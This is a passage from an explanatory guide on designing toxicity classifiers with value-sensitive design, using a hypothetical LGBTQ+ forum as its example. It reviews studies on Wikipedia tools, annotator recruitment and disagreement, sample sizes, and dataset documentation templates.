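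A team can also commit to some values in advance. The designers of UrbanSim, a simulation for city planning, decided that it had to support fairness, accountability and democracy whatever its users wanted. They let stakeholders debate other values, such as open space, business expansion and commuting times. The forum's ban on attacking outsiders is a similar commitment, because members cannot vote to remove it.

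Manders-Huits wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical framework, as do Jacobs and Huldtgren. Conwill and colleagues did so, using Catholic Social Teaching to identify seven design patterns for social media. This choice makes their standard clear and open to criticism. But many members of an LGBTQ+ forum would want a different framework, so the owners would first have to settle an argument about which one to use.

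### When values conflict

The method includes a technique called value dams and flows for choosing between designs. The team first removes any option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object (the dams). Among those left, it favours the options that many people like (the flows). Suppose the forum's owners ask members about four designs:

| Design | Strongly object | Like it |
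|---|---|---|
| Hide flagged posts automatically | 18% | 64% |
| Blur flagged posts until a reader clicks | 2% | 58% |
| Leave flagged posts up until a moderator looks | 4% | 47% |
| Use no classifier | 22% | 20% |

Automatic hiding would win an ordinary vote among the designs. If the owners first remove any design that at least 10% of people strongly object to, automatic hiding is eliminated and blurring wins. This rule gives a minority protection that it doesn't have when annotators' labels are combined by majority vote.

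The result depends on where the owners set the dam, the percentage of objectors needed to rule out a design. At 20%, automatic hiding is not ruled out, and it is the design chosen. Friedman and colleagues specify only "a small percentage", and a low threshold would let a few determined trolls block any design they disliked. The owners should therefore choose the threshold before they see the answers, and check that the people answering are members.

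Changes outside the software can sometimes resolve conflicts. Friedman and colleagues describe a company that designed a system for sharing code and knowledge together with a policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. The forum could similarly promise that a moderator will explain every removal within a day. Some members might value that more than a slightly more accurate classifier.

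### Five steps for designing an algorithm

Friedman and her colleagues mostly had products and interfaces in mind. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted their approach to algorithms, in five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and study their motivations, values and goals.
2. Choose algorithmic approaches that suit those findings, and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to deploy the prototypes, recruit participants and gather feedback.
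4. Deploy the algorithms, then refine them in response to feedback.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithms, whether the algorithms are accurate, and how they affect the community.

A machine learning team usually begins by choosing something to predict and finding historical data about it. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the team studies the stakeholders before making that choice. They think the method is best suited to problems that lack a clear ground truth, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Classifying toxicity seems to be such a problem, though they did not test the method on it.

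Their test case was a tool for recruiting volunteers to WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia editors who work together on topics such as medicine or military history. The number of active projects had fallen from a peak of about 2,157 to 506 by July 2017. The researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects answered.

Those answers changed the design. Organisers preferred to recruit experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep its beginners. The researchers therefore ranked the two groups separately so that experienced editors would not crowd out beginners. Organisers also insisted on sending the invitations themselves, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

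Over six months, 16 organisers from 18 projects received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. After the first batch, organisers complained that the tool had recommended people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, and the researchers added a filter. The most successful of the four matching algorithms counted an editor's recent edits on the project's topic. Organisers invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three. Organisers commented warmly on the tool but rated the people it recommended slightly under 3 out of 5 on average.

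Invitations from organisers mainly benefited "experienced newcomers", who had made between 100 and 999 edits. Their edits within the project were 19% lower in the week after the invitation than in the week before, while edits by similar people whom nobody contacted fell by 62%. Zhu and colleagues call this a 43% increase over the comparison group, but the figure is the difference in percentage points between the two declines. Invitations had no measurable effect on beginners, and the researchers' own template invitations had none on either group.

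Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that organisers may have invited the keenest people. If that were the whole explanation, the experienced editors organisers passed over should have done worse than the comparison group. Organisers invited about a third of those recommended, so the shortfall should have been about 22 percentage points, assuming the recommended editors were otherwise like the comparison group. The actual shortfall was 5 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include 22, so we can't tell from these data whether this is the whole explanation.

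For someone building a content classifier, the case is useful mainly as evidence about the early steps. A survey of 59 people led to two design decisions that the researchers might not otherwise have made, and users quickly found a fault that the researchers had missed. It is weaker evidence about results, because nobody built a comparison tool without using the method. The tool was also a recommender, so an organiser could ignore its mistakes, whereas a forum member can't ignore the removal of her post. And although newcomers were among the stakeholders, the researchers surveyed organisers and relied on earlier studies for newcomers' needs. The forum would make the same compromise if it asked only its moderators what members want.

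This took nine months of design, deployment and evaluation for a tool that 16 organisers used. Zhu and colleagues accept that their method might cost more than ordinary machine learning. Making the method easier to start may not be enough to get people to use it. Sadek and colleagues shortlisted 21 responsible-AI toolkits aimed at technical practitioners and found signs of recent use for only six. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, argues for infrastructure to support this kind of work instead of more tools. For small forums, that could mean that one forum does the interviews and publishes what it learned, and others correct the findings for their own members.

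### A classifier with many users

The second Wikipedia case is much closer to content moderation. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, was a set of models that scored Wikipedia edits by how likely they were to be damaging. It went online in July 2015 and eventually supported 42 language editions. Volunteers and staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built tools that used the scores to highlight suspicious edits for human reviewers.

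Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people, including Wikimedia staff, volunteer developers, outside researchers and editors. They expected these groups to emphasise different values and were surprised to find no obvious conflicts between them. Five values came up across the groups:

- reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia
- leaving final decisions to people
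- supporting different ways of working
- engaging positively with all kinds of editors, especially newcomers
- establishing that people and algorithms can be trusted

The agreement may partly reflect who took part. Most of the editors had made thousands of edits, and Smith and colleagues say newcomers were especially hard to recruit. People who gave up on Wikipedia after a tool reversed their first edits would have been even harder to find, and they might have ranked the five values differently. The creator of ORES was both an interviewee and a co-author, although the team excluded him from the analysis and from writing the results.

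People who agreed on all five values still faced difficult choices, because the values conflict. Reversing bad edits within seconds saves work, but it discourages well-meaning beginners. One developer suggested leaving some honest mistakes up for half an hour or even a day. The creator of ORES also chose not to use an editor's past warnings as an input. He estimated that using them could have halved the number of edits people had to review, but he did not want to judge edits by their authors' "rap sheets".

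The forum faces the same choice. A member's history of removed posts would probably help predict which of her posts moderators will remove next. But if the news site's classifier had wrongly hidden her jokes, those mistakes would count against everything she wrote afterwards. A developer who learned this from interviews would leave removal histories out of the training data, or at least count only removals a moderator had confirmed.

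ORES also shows how a system can fail to serve the values its makers intended. A developer built Patrobot, a Spanish Wikipedia bot that reversed any edit ORES rated as more likely than not to be vandalism. Only 25% of the edits it reversed were damaging. It ran for weeks, and the community could not switch it off. ORES's documentation explained how to choose a better setting, but ORES's creator pointed out that a developer with no background in machine learning might not know to look for that guidance.

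Equally accurate scores would have done much less harm in a queue for human reviewers, who would have looked at three good edits for every bad one. Editors told Smith and colleagues that they would rather a tool flag too much than too little when a person will check the results. Which errors matter most therefore depends on what will happen to a flagged post.

School assignment is a better-known example of a system failing to deliver the values its designers intended. Many American school districts assign students using matching algorithms that their designers wanted to be transparent and equitable. San Francisco's district voted to replace its system after it frustrated families and failed to make education more equitable. In 2021, Samantha Robertson and colleagues analysed the system using value-sensitive design and concluded that it relied on assumptions about families that did not hold,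 particularly for those facing economic hardship.

Zhu and colleagues' fourth and fifth steps are meant to catch such failures, but they can do so only while the original team is still collecting feedback. Patrobot's developer was working outside that process, and so is a forum that downloads someone else's classifier. The team's findings help them only if they come with the data. This is one purpose of data statements, a form of dataset documentation that grew out of value-sensitive design.

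### From stakeholders to data requirements

Knowing what people value does not tell a developer what data to collect. A 2026 study of social media and mental well-being, summarised in Delft Design for Values' *SIG Talks*, likewise treats turning an abstract value into concrete design features as a key challenge. For a classifier, one way to do it is to give each stakeholder group a row in a table and ask what its values imply about annotators and errors. After a dozen interviews, the forum's table might look like this:

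| Stakeholders | What matters to them | Who labels | What to record about annotators | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who post about their lives | Using their own words and describing abuse | Members of at least six months, and people who left in the past year | Which slurs could be aimed at them | Hiding a self-description or quoted abuse |
| Members who mostly read, including newcomers | Not meeting abuse | The same people, plus newcomers for a small test set | Age group, time on the forum, past experience of abuse | Missing an attack that contains no slur |
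| Moderators | A queue they can finish | Moderators, applying the written rule | Moderating experience | Too many false alarms |
| Outsiders whom members write about | Not being threatened or abused | People outside the forum, applying the rule on outsiders | How important religion is to them | Missing a threat |
| Visitors who come to attack members | Being heard | Nobody, because they want to drive members away | Nothing | Hiding fair criticism |

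Not every stakeholder belongs to the group whose values the classifier represents. Newcomers have a great deal at stake, but the owners decided that the classifier should reproduce the judgement of people who know the forum. The newcomers' test set lets the owners see where the two groups disagree without training the classifier on newcomers' labels. Outsiders have a similar role. In the last row, the owners give hostile visitors no say and state the reason, so anyone who thinks they have mistaken critics for attackers can object.

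The fourth column draws partly on the group differences that Kumar and colleagues measured. It includes age because they found young adults more likely than others to call a comment toxic. Gender made no significant difference in their general sample, but it could matter a lot for a slur aimed at lesbians. Asking annotators which slurs could be aimed at them captures this more directly than asking their gender. The answers may reveal an annotator's sexuality, so the forum should make the question optional and store the answers separately from usernames.

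The last column affects which posts the forum needs to collect. Suppose 2% of its posts contain a slur. A random sample of 500 would include about ten, so one mistake would change the error rate by ten percentage points. If the owners instead collected 150 harmless posts containing slurs and the classifier wrongly hid 15, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 5% and 15%. They would also need a separate set of attacks that contain no slurs, which would be harder to collect because they can't be found with a word list.

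Once the table is written, the owners can compare it with the classifier they already have. The news site's labels came from the general public, so they do not meet the criteria in the first two rows. If the site recorded nothing about its annotators, the owners also cannot pick out the labels that LGBTQ+ people gave. The owners can find these problems before any member loses a post.

The table can also show that some of the work is unnecessary. If the forum receives 400 posts a day and 2% contain a slur, a simple word list would find those eight posts, and two volunteers could read them all. The forum could then leave those posts out of the classifier's task and spend its annotators' time on attacks without slurs, which moderators have no easy way to find.

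## Recruiting annotators and writing their instructions

The forum's table lists who should label which posts. The owners still have to find those people and write a question for them, and a mistake at either step can produce labels that don't reflect the members' judgement. The people who sign up may differ from the rest of the membership, or they may answer a different question from the one the owners intended.

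### Opinions and rulings

A builder can ask annotators for their own opinions of a post or ask them to judge whether it breaks a rule someone else has set. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, disagreement shows that people see the post differently, whereas in prescriptive annotation it means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself, but they object to builders who never choose between them, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of people's opinions nor a consistent application of one standard.

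To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
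| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | The definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agreed and *P*ₑ is the share who would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The results imply that the group that gave opinions would have reached about 67% agreement by chance, not much below its actual 73.9%, because roughly four in five of its labels were the same.

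Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles missing labels and rating scales. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling the same labels. Researchers interpret it like kappa and usually call 0.80 high.

The short definition did not increase agreement among annotators. Those who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their opinions, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. A builder who gives annotators a one-paragraph definition may therefore mistake their personal opinions for judgments based on the definition.

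Detailed guidelines shift the choice of values from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines. This can help, because people can read a written standard and object to it. But a kappa of 0.78 shows only that the annotators applied the guidelines similarly, and all 20 could still misread a reclaimed slur in the same way. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, and recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive annotation.

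Descriptive annotation has a different weakness. When annotators are asked whether a post is racist, one who shares its prejudice gets the same say as everyone else. This matters much more when the builder recruits whoever is available than when the builder deliberately chooses whose opinions to collect.

The forum needs both kinds of label. The owners could ask members, "Should we hide this post?" and tell them there is no right answer. They could give moderators the written rule and ask whether the post breaks it. They should keep the two sets of labels separate. If members want a post hidden but the rule allows it, the rule may be at fault, and averaging the labels would conceal the disagreement.

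A classifier's score can depend heavily on whose labels are used. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) started with posts that a contractor had labelled, following set guidelines, for how strongly they called for radical action. The researchers knew little about how the contractor had worked, so they had two linguists relabel the French posts and many of the English ones using their own judgement. A model trained on the contractor's French labels scored 65.7 out of 100 when tested against the contractor's labels, but 52.6 against majority labels. This gives little evidence about whose labels were better, because two linguists are too few to represent any particular group, and they developed their own guidelines as they worked.

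### Guessing what the requester wants

Annotators may not give their own opinion even when the instructions plainly ask for it. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. Staff at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. Annotators took difficult cases to a reviewer, who could pass them up through a team leader and a quality analyst to the client.

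A potential client asked annotators in Buenos Aires to count vehicles at a petrol station and let them invent the categories. The annotators were uncomfortable with this unusual freedom. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. A reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

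A client asked annotators in Sofia to sort photographs of faces by sex, age and seven ethnic labels. The annotators, most of them refugees from the Middle East, told the researchers that this was easy, and nobody had raised a question about it. A builder looking only at the labels would have seen a smooth project with little disagreement.

Miceli and colleagues studied images rather than comments, and they did not measure how many labels would have changed if annotators had felt free to answer differently. But crowd workers have a similar reason to give the answer they think the requester wants, because they can lose money if the requester dislikes their work. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, often because the instructions were unclear.

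Qualifying tests can remove dissenters before labelling begins. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of raters' identities at Google's Jigsaw unit, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues gave a contractor 50 screening questions. Candidates had to get at least 75% right, and the contractor chose the highest scorers. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying, but a candidate with an unusual idea of what counts as an insult could still fail. Excluding such candidates makes an apparently descriptive dataset partly prescriptive.

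Some researchers have tried giving annotators more influence. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues hired seven people in the United States through a staffing agency to label news comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The annotators discussed examples during training and helped rewrite the definitions, then met a researcher every week. They also had to consider what each comment's author meant.

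The forum could copy the discussions about definitions, but it should be more careful with the weekly meetings, where the researchers presented agreement results and the group went over difficult examples. One group also received a raise from $15 to $18 an hour after working quickly with good agreement scores. This approach makes sense for teaching people to apply a shared definition, but it rewards members for thinking alike when the aim is to learn what they think.

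The forum's members should label posts alone before they discuss them, and its owners should pay for all completed work regardless of the answers. To catch people who click at random, the owners can include a few posts with instructions such as "choose 'hide' for this one". They should never test attention with posts that members might dispute.

### Recruiting by identity

Goyal and colleagues studied whether annotators' identities affected their ratings. They used 25,500 news comments, of which a third mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned neither. The American raters were divided into three pools: people who identified as LGBTQ, people who identified as African American, and a control pool who identified as neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for a total of 382,500.

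The average differences were small. LGBTQ raters had about 1.04 times the control raters' odds of giving a more toxic rating. If a control rater had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ rater would have about a 21% chance. African American raters did not differ significantly from control raters on toxicity, though they were more likely to see threats and slightly less likely to see insults.

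Kumar and colleagues found a much larger multiplier, 1.64, in a sample weighted towards contested comments. In Jigsaw's study, at least 70% of the comments had scored below 0.6 on Perspective, and the raters had all passed the screening test and were between 18 and 35. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap in Jigsaw's study.

Raters sometimes disagreed sharply along group lines about individual comments. Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. The reverse happened with a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, which all five LGBTQ raters and no control raters called toxic. On about 12% of comments, each identity pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, which helps explain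 why the overall averages were so close.

Much of that 12% is probably due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools of five people drawn from the same population would differ by at least a point on more than 11% of comments. Ratings of easy comments vary less than this, so some of the differences are presumably real, but Goyal and colleagues did not compare two control pools to find out how many. They released the individual ratings, so anyone can reassign raters to pools at random and count again.

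Goyal and colleagues recommend using identity-based pools for comments that mention identity, because 71% of the comments with large gaps between pools mentioned it, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because comments about identity may divide annotators within every pool, which would also make pools of five differ more often by chance.

They also trained a model on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had a ROC AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control model. The same model did worse than the control on a test set of news comments labelled by ordinary crowd workers, scoring 0.869 against 0.903. The second result might mean that the LGBTQ pool's labels were less useful, or that they represented a view that the test set's annotators did not share.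 A builder cannot tell which without deciding whose labels the test should use.

### Recruiting by attitude

Identity may matter partly because it correlates with certain beliefs. Sap and colleagues (2021) measured those beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and then answer questions about racism, free speech, the harm of hate speech and several other subjects.

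People who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Racism ratings also correlated with believing that hate speech is harmful (0.53) and with being conservative (−0.44). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts, but Black participants rated them as slightly more offensive, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations.

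If we convert these results to a common measure, scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, while race accounts for about 1%. Race would account for only about 2% even if half the participants had been Black instead of 13%. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a person's beliefs about racism are nearly the same thing as their judgement of whether a post is racist.

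In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Racist beliefs again predicted milder ratings of anti-Black posts, though more weakly. Conservatives were more likely to rate posts written in African American English as offensive and racist. The researchers found no effect of the annotator's race on these ratings, although they had expected one. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not have stopped a classifier from penalising this dialect.

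If the forum recruited annotators for their attitudes, it would come close to choosing their answers. If the owners accept only people who think hate speech does serious harm, the classifier will hide more posts, and the owners will have made that decision while appearing to consult members. They can exclude people who despise the membership, since they have already publicly committed to giving hostile visitors no say. Otherwise, attitude questions are more useful for checking whether the members who volunteered resemble those who did not.

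### Recruiting by experience or activism

In Waseem's 2016 study, activists were less likely than ordinary crowd workers to label posts as racist or sexist. Goyal and colleagues point out that Waseem combined feminist and antiracist activists into one group, which hides any difference between the two. They also cite later work in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans. Annotators who have experience fighting one prejudice may not be skilled at recognising another, or familiar with every dialect.

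The more recent *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) compared activists with other people who had a professional or academic interest in the problem. Its dataset, CADE, contains 2,094 YouTube comments on controversies involving six celebrities, with an average of 5.7 annotations per comment. The 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. They watched a news report on each controversy, then labelled comments as attacking, defending or neutral towards the celebrity and rated their acceptability from 1 to 4.

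Annotators agreed more about whether a comment attacked the celebrity (alpha = 0.50) than about whether it was acceptable (alpha = 0.22). This supports the suggestion that experienced readers should decide what a comment means but not what the forum allows.

Annotators' average ratings differed little by the role for which Lo and colleagues had recruited them. On the four-point scale, where higher means less acceptable, activists averaged 2.09, researchers 2.04 and students 2.02. Lo and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values and used the answers to sort people into two clusters, one of which cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. These moral profiles had no statistically significant relationship with gender, age or role. Both clusters gave an average rating of 2.03.

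The equal averages hid differences over particular celebrities. The cluster that cared more about loyalty rated comments about Ellen DeGeneres as less acceptable than the other cluster did (2.27 against 2.05) and comments about Andrew Tate as more acceptable (1.66 against 1.78). Lo and colleagues conclude that morality drives disagreement more than gender or role does, but their evidence for that ranking is weak. The smaller cluster had only 16 people, and the significance tests appear to treat every label as independent, although each person gave about 35 labels per celebrity. The annotators were unpaid volunteers, mostly white and Italian, who knew these controversies largely as spectators.

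For the forum, the finding that gaps depend on the subject is more useful than the ranking. Activists and other members might give similar ratings overall but differ sharply over posts about religion. The owners would notice this only if they compared the groups' ratings on each subject.

### Disagreement within the targeted communities

Annotators recruited from the group a slur targets should at least know how the group uses it. Chance and colleagues tested whether such annotators agree with each other. Besides the LGBTQIA+ annotators described earlier, they recruited Black annotators for posts containing the n-word and women for posts containing "bitch". They advertised through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for AI researchers. Of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey, 21 completed the task. The paper is inconsistent about how many annotators worked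 on each slur, but its tables fit six for the anti-gay slur, six for the n-word and nine for "bitch".

Each annotator read 100 posts and answered seven questions, including who the slur was aimed at and whether a moderation system should report the post. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for "bitch". These figures appear to be averages over all seven questions, one of which was optional. Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory, reaching 0.33 for "bitch". Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs on whether to report a post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

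Alpha can be low even when annotators hold similar views. For n-word posts by outsiders, alpha was −0.06 on whether to report them. Suppose each annotator would report 95% of such posts, but the exceptions differed from person to person. Any two annotators would agree about 90% of the time, yet alpha would be close to zero because chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The researchers do not give raw agreement for this question, so the result could reflect near-unanimity as easily as conflict.

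Missing context also caused disagreement. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the anti-gay slur to mean a cigarette, and some used "bitch" to mean a dog. Annotators saw only the text, without the author's profile or the replies. Forum members would have more context and might agree more.

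These explanations are incomplete. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators and found that their reactions to a slur depended on their families, where they had lived and how others had used the word against them. The annotators also had unusually similar professional backgrounds, so a broader sample from the same communities could well have been more divided. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample and do not generalise from theirs.

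In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, 20 annotators gave their personal opinions of tweets, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.20). Annotators in the slur study agreed about as little, even though they shared an identity with the people each slur targets. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different posts and questions.

Group membership can still suggest that an annotator has a stake in the result and probably knows how the group uses a word, but it can't establish the annotator's opinion. A pool that includes enough members can show how opinion in the group is distributed. If the forum asks one lesbian whether to hide a joke, it learns what she thinks, and it would need to ask many more to learn what lesbians on the forum think.

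### How many annotators it takes

Even a diverse pool of annotators can leave many comments without a label from a minority group. Suppose that 10% of the news site's annotators belong to a group and that the site assigns five annotators to each comment at random. About 59% of comments (0.9⁵) would get no label from the group, 33% would get exactly one, and fewer than 1% would get the three or more needed for a majority. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one label from the group, the site would need 29 annotators per comment.

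One label per comment would not show what the group thinks anyway. Suppose that 30% of other people and 60% of the group would call a particular comment toxic. The usual formula for the number of annotators needed from each side to detect this gap is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.3 and 0.6, and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The formula gives about 42 annotators from each side. Detecting a gap between 30% and 40% would take about 356 from each side. If the site kept drawing annotators at random, it would need about 420 in total for a single comment to get 42 from the group.

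Röttger and colleagues similarly estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes "dozens, if not hundreds" of annotators per item. Recent projects still use far fewer. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of AI safety in six Asian countries, used a majority vote of three native raters for each sampled response. If 70% of people in a country consider a response appropriate, a majority of three randomly chosen people will judge it inappropriate about 22% of the time.

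The news site could spend a budget of 5,000 labels in several ways:

| Design | Comments covered | Labels from the group on each comment |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators at random | 1,000 | None on about 590, one on about 330, two or more on about 80 |
| Five annotators, with two places reserved for the group | 1,000 | Two |
| A shared test set, with 42 annotators from each side | 59 | 42 |

Setting a quota, or reserving places for the group, guarantees that every comment has labels from its members. Sap and colleagues did this in their second study. But two labels don't reliably show the group's opinion of a single comment. If 60% of the group would call it toxic, two randomly chosen members will both say so only 36% of the time. Quotas also put a heavy burden on the people they are meant to include. In this design, a tenth of the annotators would supply two-fifths of the labels, so each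 would read six times as many comments as anyone else, including abuse aimed at people like them.

The shared test set can show how the group judges particular comments, much as Sap and colleagues did by having 641 people rate 15 posts. The set covers few comments, so the site has to choose them well. The site also needs to expect some false positives, because testing 59 comments at the 5% level would produce about three even if the groups held identical views.

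Pooling means analysing many comments together instead of testing them one at a time. With the quota design, the site would have 2,000 labels from the group and 3,000 from everyone else, enough to estimate the average gap quite precisely if each label came from a different person. But some annotators are strict about everything and others are lenient, so 100 labels from one person carry much less information than one label from each of 100 people. This divides the effective number of labels by roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of labels per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from people's general strictness.

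Suppose *ρ* is 0.1. If ten members of the group give 100 labels each, their 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. If 50 members give 20 labels each, the total carries about as much information as 345 independent labels. The site should therefore recruit more people before it asks anyone for more labels, and use a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each annotator is. Goyal and colleagues' regression does not seem to have included a separate adjustment for each annotator, so their estimates are probably less precise than the published margins suggest.

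Pooling different kinds of comment also lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as the CADE results show, so the site should decide in advance which kinds to analyse separately. For the forum, sensible categories would be self-descriptions containing slurs, quoted abuse, and attacks without slurs.

A small forum may not have 42 willing members of any group. A workable plan would have 50 long-standing members label 40 posts each, which gives 400 training posts with five labels apiece. Those members and any willing newcomers could then all label the same 30 posts, ten from each category. With 20 newcomers, the forum could detect only very wide gaps between the two groups on a single post, but it could usefully estimate the gap for each category. If the forum cannot manage even that, it should describe the labels as the views of the people who gave them and not claim that they represent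 the membership.

### Which raw data to keep

Most of these analyses are impossible if the builder saves only the majority label. Denton and colleagues advise publishing individual responses alongside any combined label where possible, and Goyal and colleagues did so.

The forum should store one row for each annotator's answer to each post. Each row should include a code that stays the same for that annotator, the answer on its original scale, the exact wording of the question, and any context the annotator saw. The forum should not reduce a four-point rating to toxic or not toxic, because that loses the difference between mild and strong objections. If annotators change their answers after a discussion, the forum should keep both versions.

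Blank answers are also worth keeping, because they can show that an annotator considered herself the wrong person to ask. In the slur study, annotators left about 12% of the required answers blank for "bitch" but under 1% for the n-word. One annotator skipped posts that also contained slurs against groups she did not belong to.

The forum should also have each annotator label a few posts twice, some days apart, to tell whether annotators consistently disagree with each other or vary in their own answers. It should record how it found each annotator, which quota they counted toward, and how many candidates failed any screening test and why.

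## Recording who labelled the data

The forum's owners know how they found their annotators and what they asked them, but someone who downloads the labels in two years will need dataset documentation to find out. Since 2018, researchers have published several templates for this documentation, some with much more room for information about annotators than others.

### What the templates cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components and list their test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover everything from the reasons for making a dataset to the plans for maintaining it. Some would help the forum a lot, such as whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. It covers annotators in much less detail. The closest question is who took part in collecting the data, with students, crowdworkers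 and contractors as examples, and how much they were paid, so "crowdworkers, at $12 an hour" would be a complete answer.

Data statements are a similar format for language data. In *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements Schema*, which covers the current version, McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) suggest describing annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages and training, as well as describing whoever wrote the guidelines. Sexual orientation is not on their list, so the news site could follow every suggestion and still not tell the forum what it most needs to know. The guide does advise consulting communities early about which categories to use, but the site would have had to think of LGBTQ+ readers before it could consult them.

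*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a documentation format developed with 12 teams at a large technology company. Its 31 themes include intended applications, the labelling process and the rules for settling disagreements between labellers. The questions have three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For a sensitive attribute such as sexual orientation, the writer first states whether the dataset contains it, then whether the team collected it on purpose, and finally why it is there and how it might affect use. Teams found the last kind of question hardest because they had to put into words what they knew but had never written down. Data Cards are for readers with access to technical expertise, so a forum member whose post is removed would need a different explanation.

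Croissant is a format for describing datasets that software can read. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) adds fields to it for the annotation process, the instructions and the annotators' demographics. *Croissant* (2024) lists the field names, such as "rai:annotatorDemographics". If enough builders filled in that field, the forum could search a repository for labels by LGBTQ+ annotators instead of reading hundreds of papers. But software can easily check only that the field isn't empty, so an entry as vague as "crowdworkers" would pass. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because writing them is supposed to make dataset creators think.

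*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is the only one of the five designed specifically for crowdsourced annotation, and it covers more of what the forum needs than the other four.

| Template | Who the annotators were | Why the builder chose them | Perspectives favoured or excluded | Whether annotator-level labels are available | When labels may expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
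| Datasheets | Type of worker and pay | No | No | Partly: whether the raw data survive | Partly: plans for updates |
| Data statements, version 3 | Yes | Not directly | No | No, only agreement figures | Partly: labelling dates and plans for updates |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| Data Cards | Partly: under the labelling process | Partly: under motivations | No separate theme | Partly: under adjudication rules | Partly: versions and maintenance |
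| Croissant responsible-AI fields | Yes | No separate field | No separate field | Partly: how raw annotations became labels | Partly: maintenance plan |

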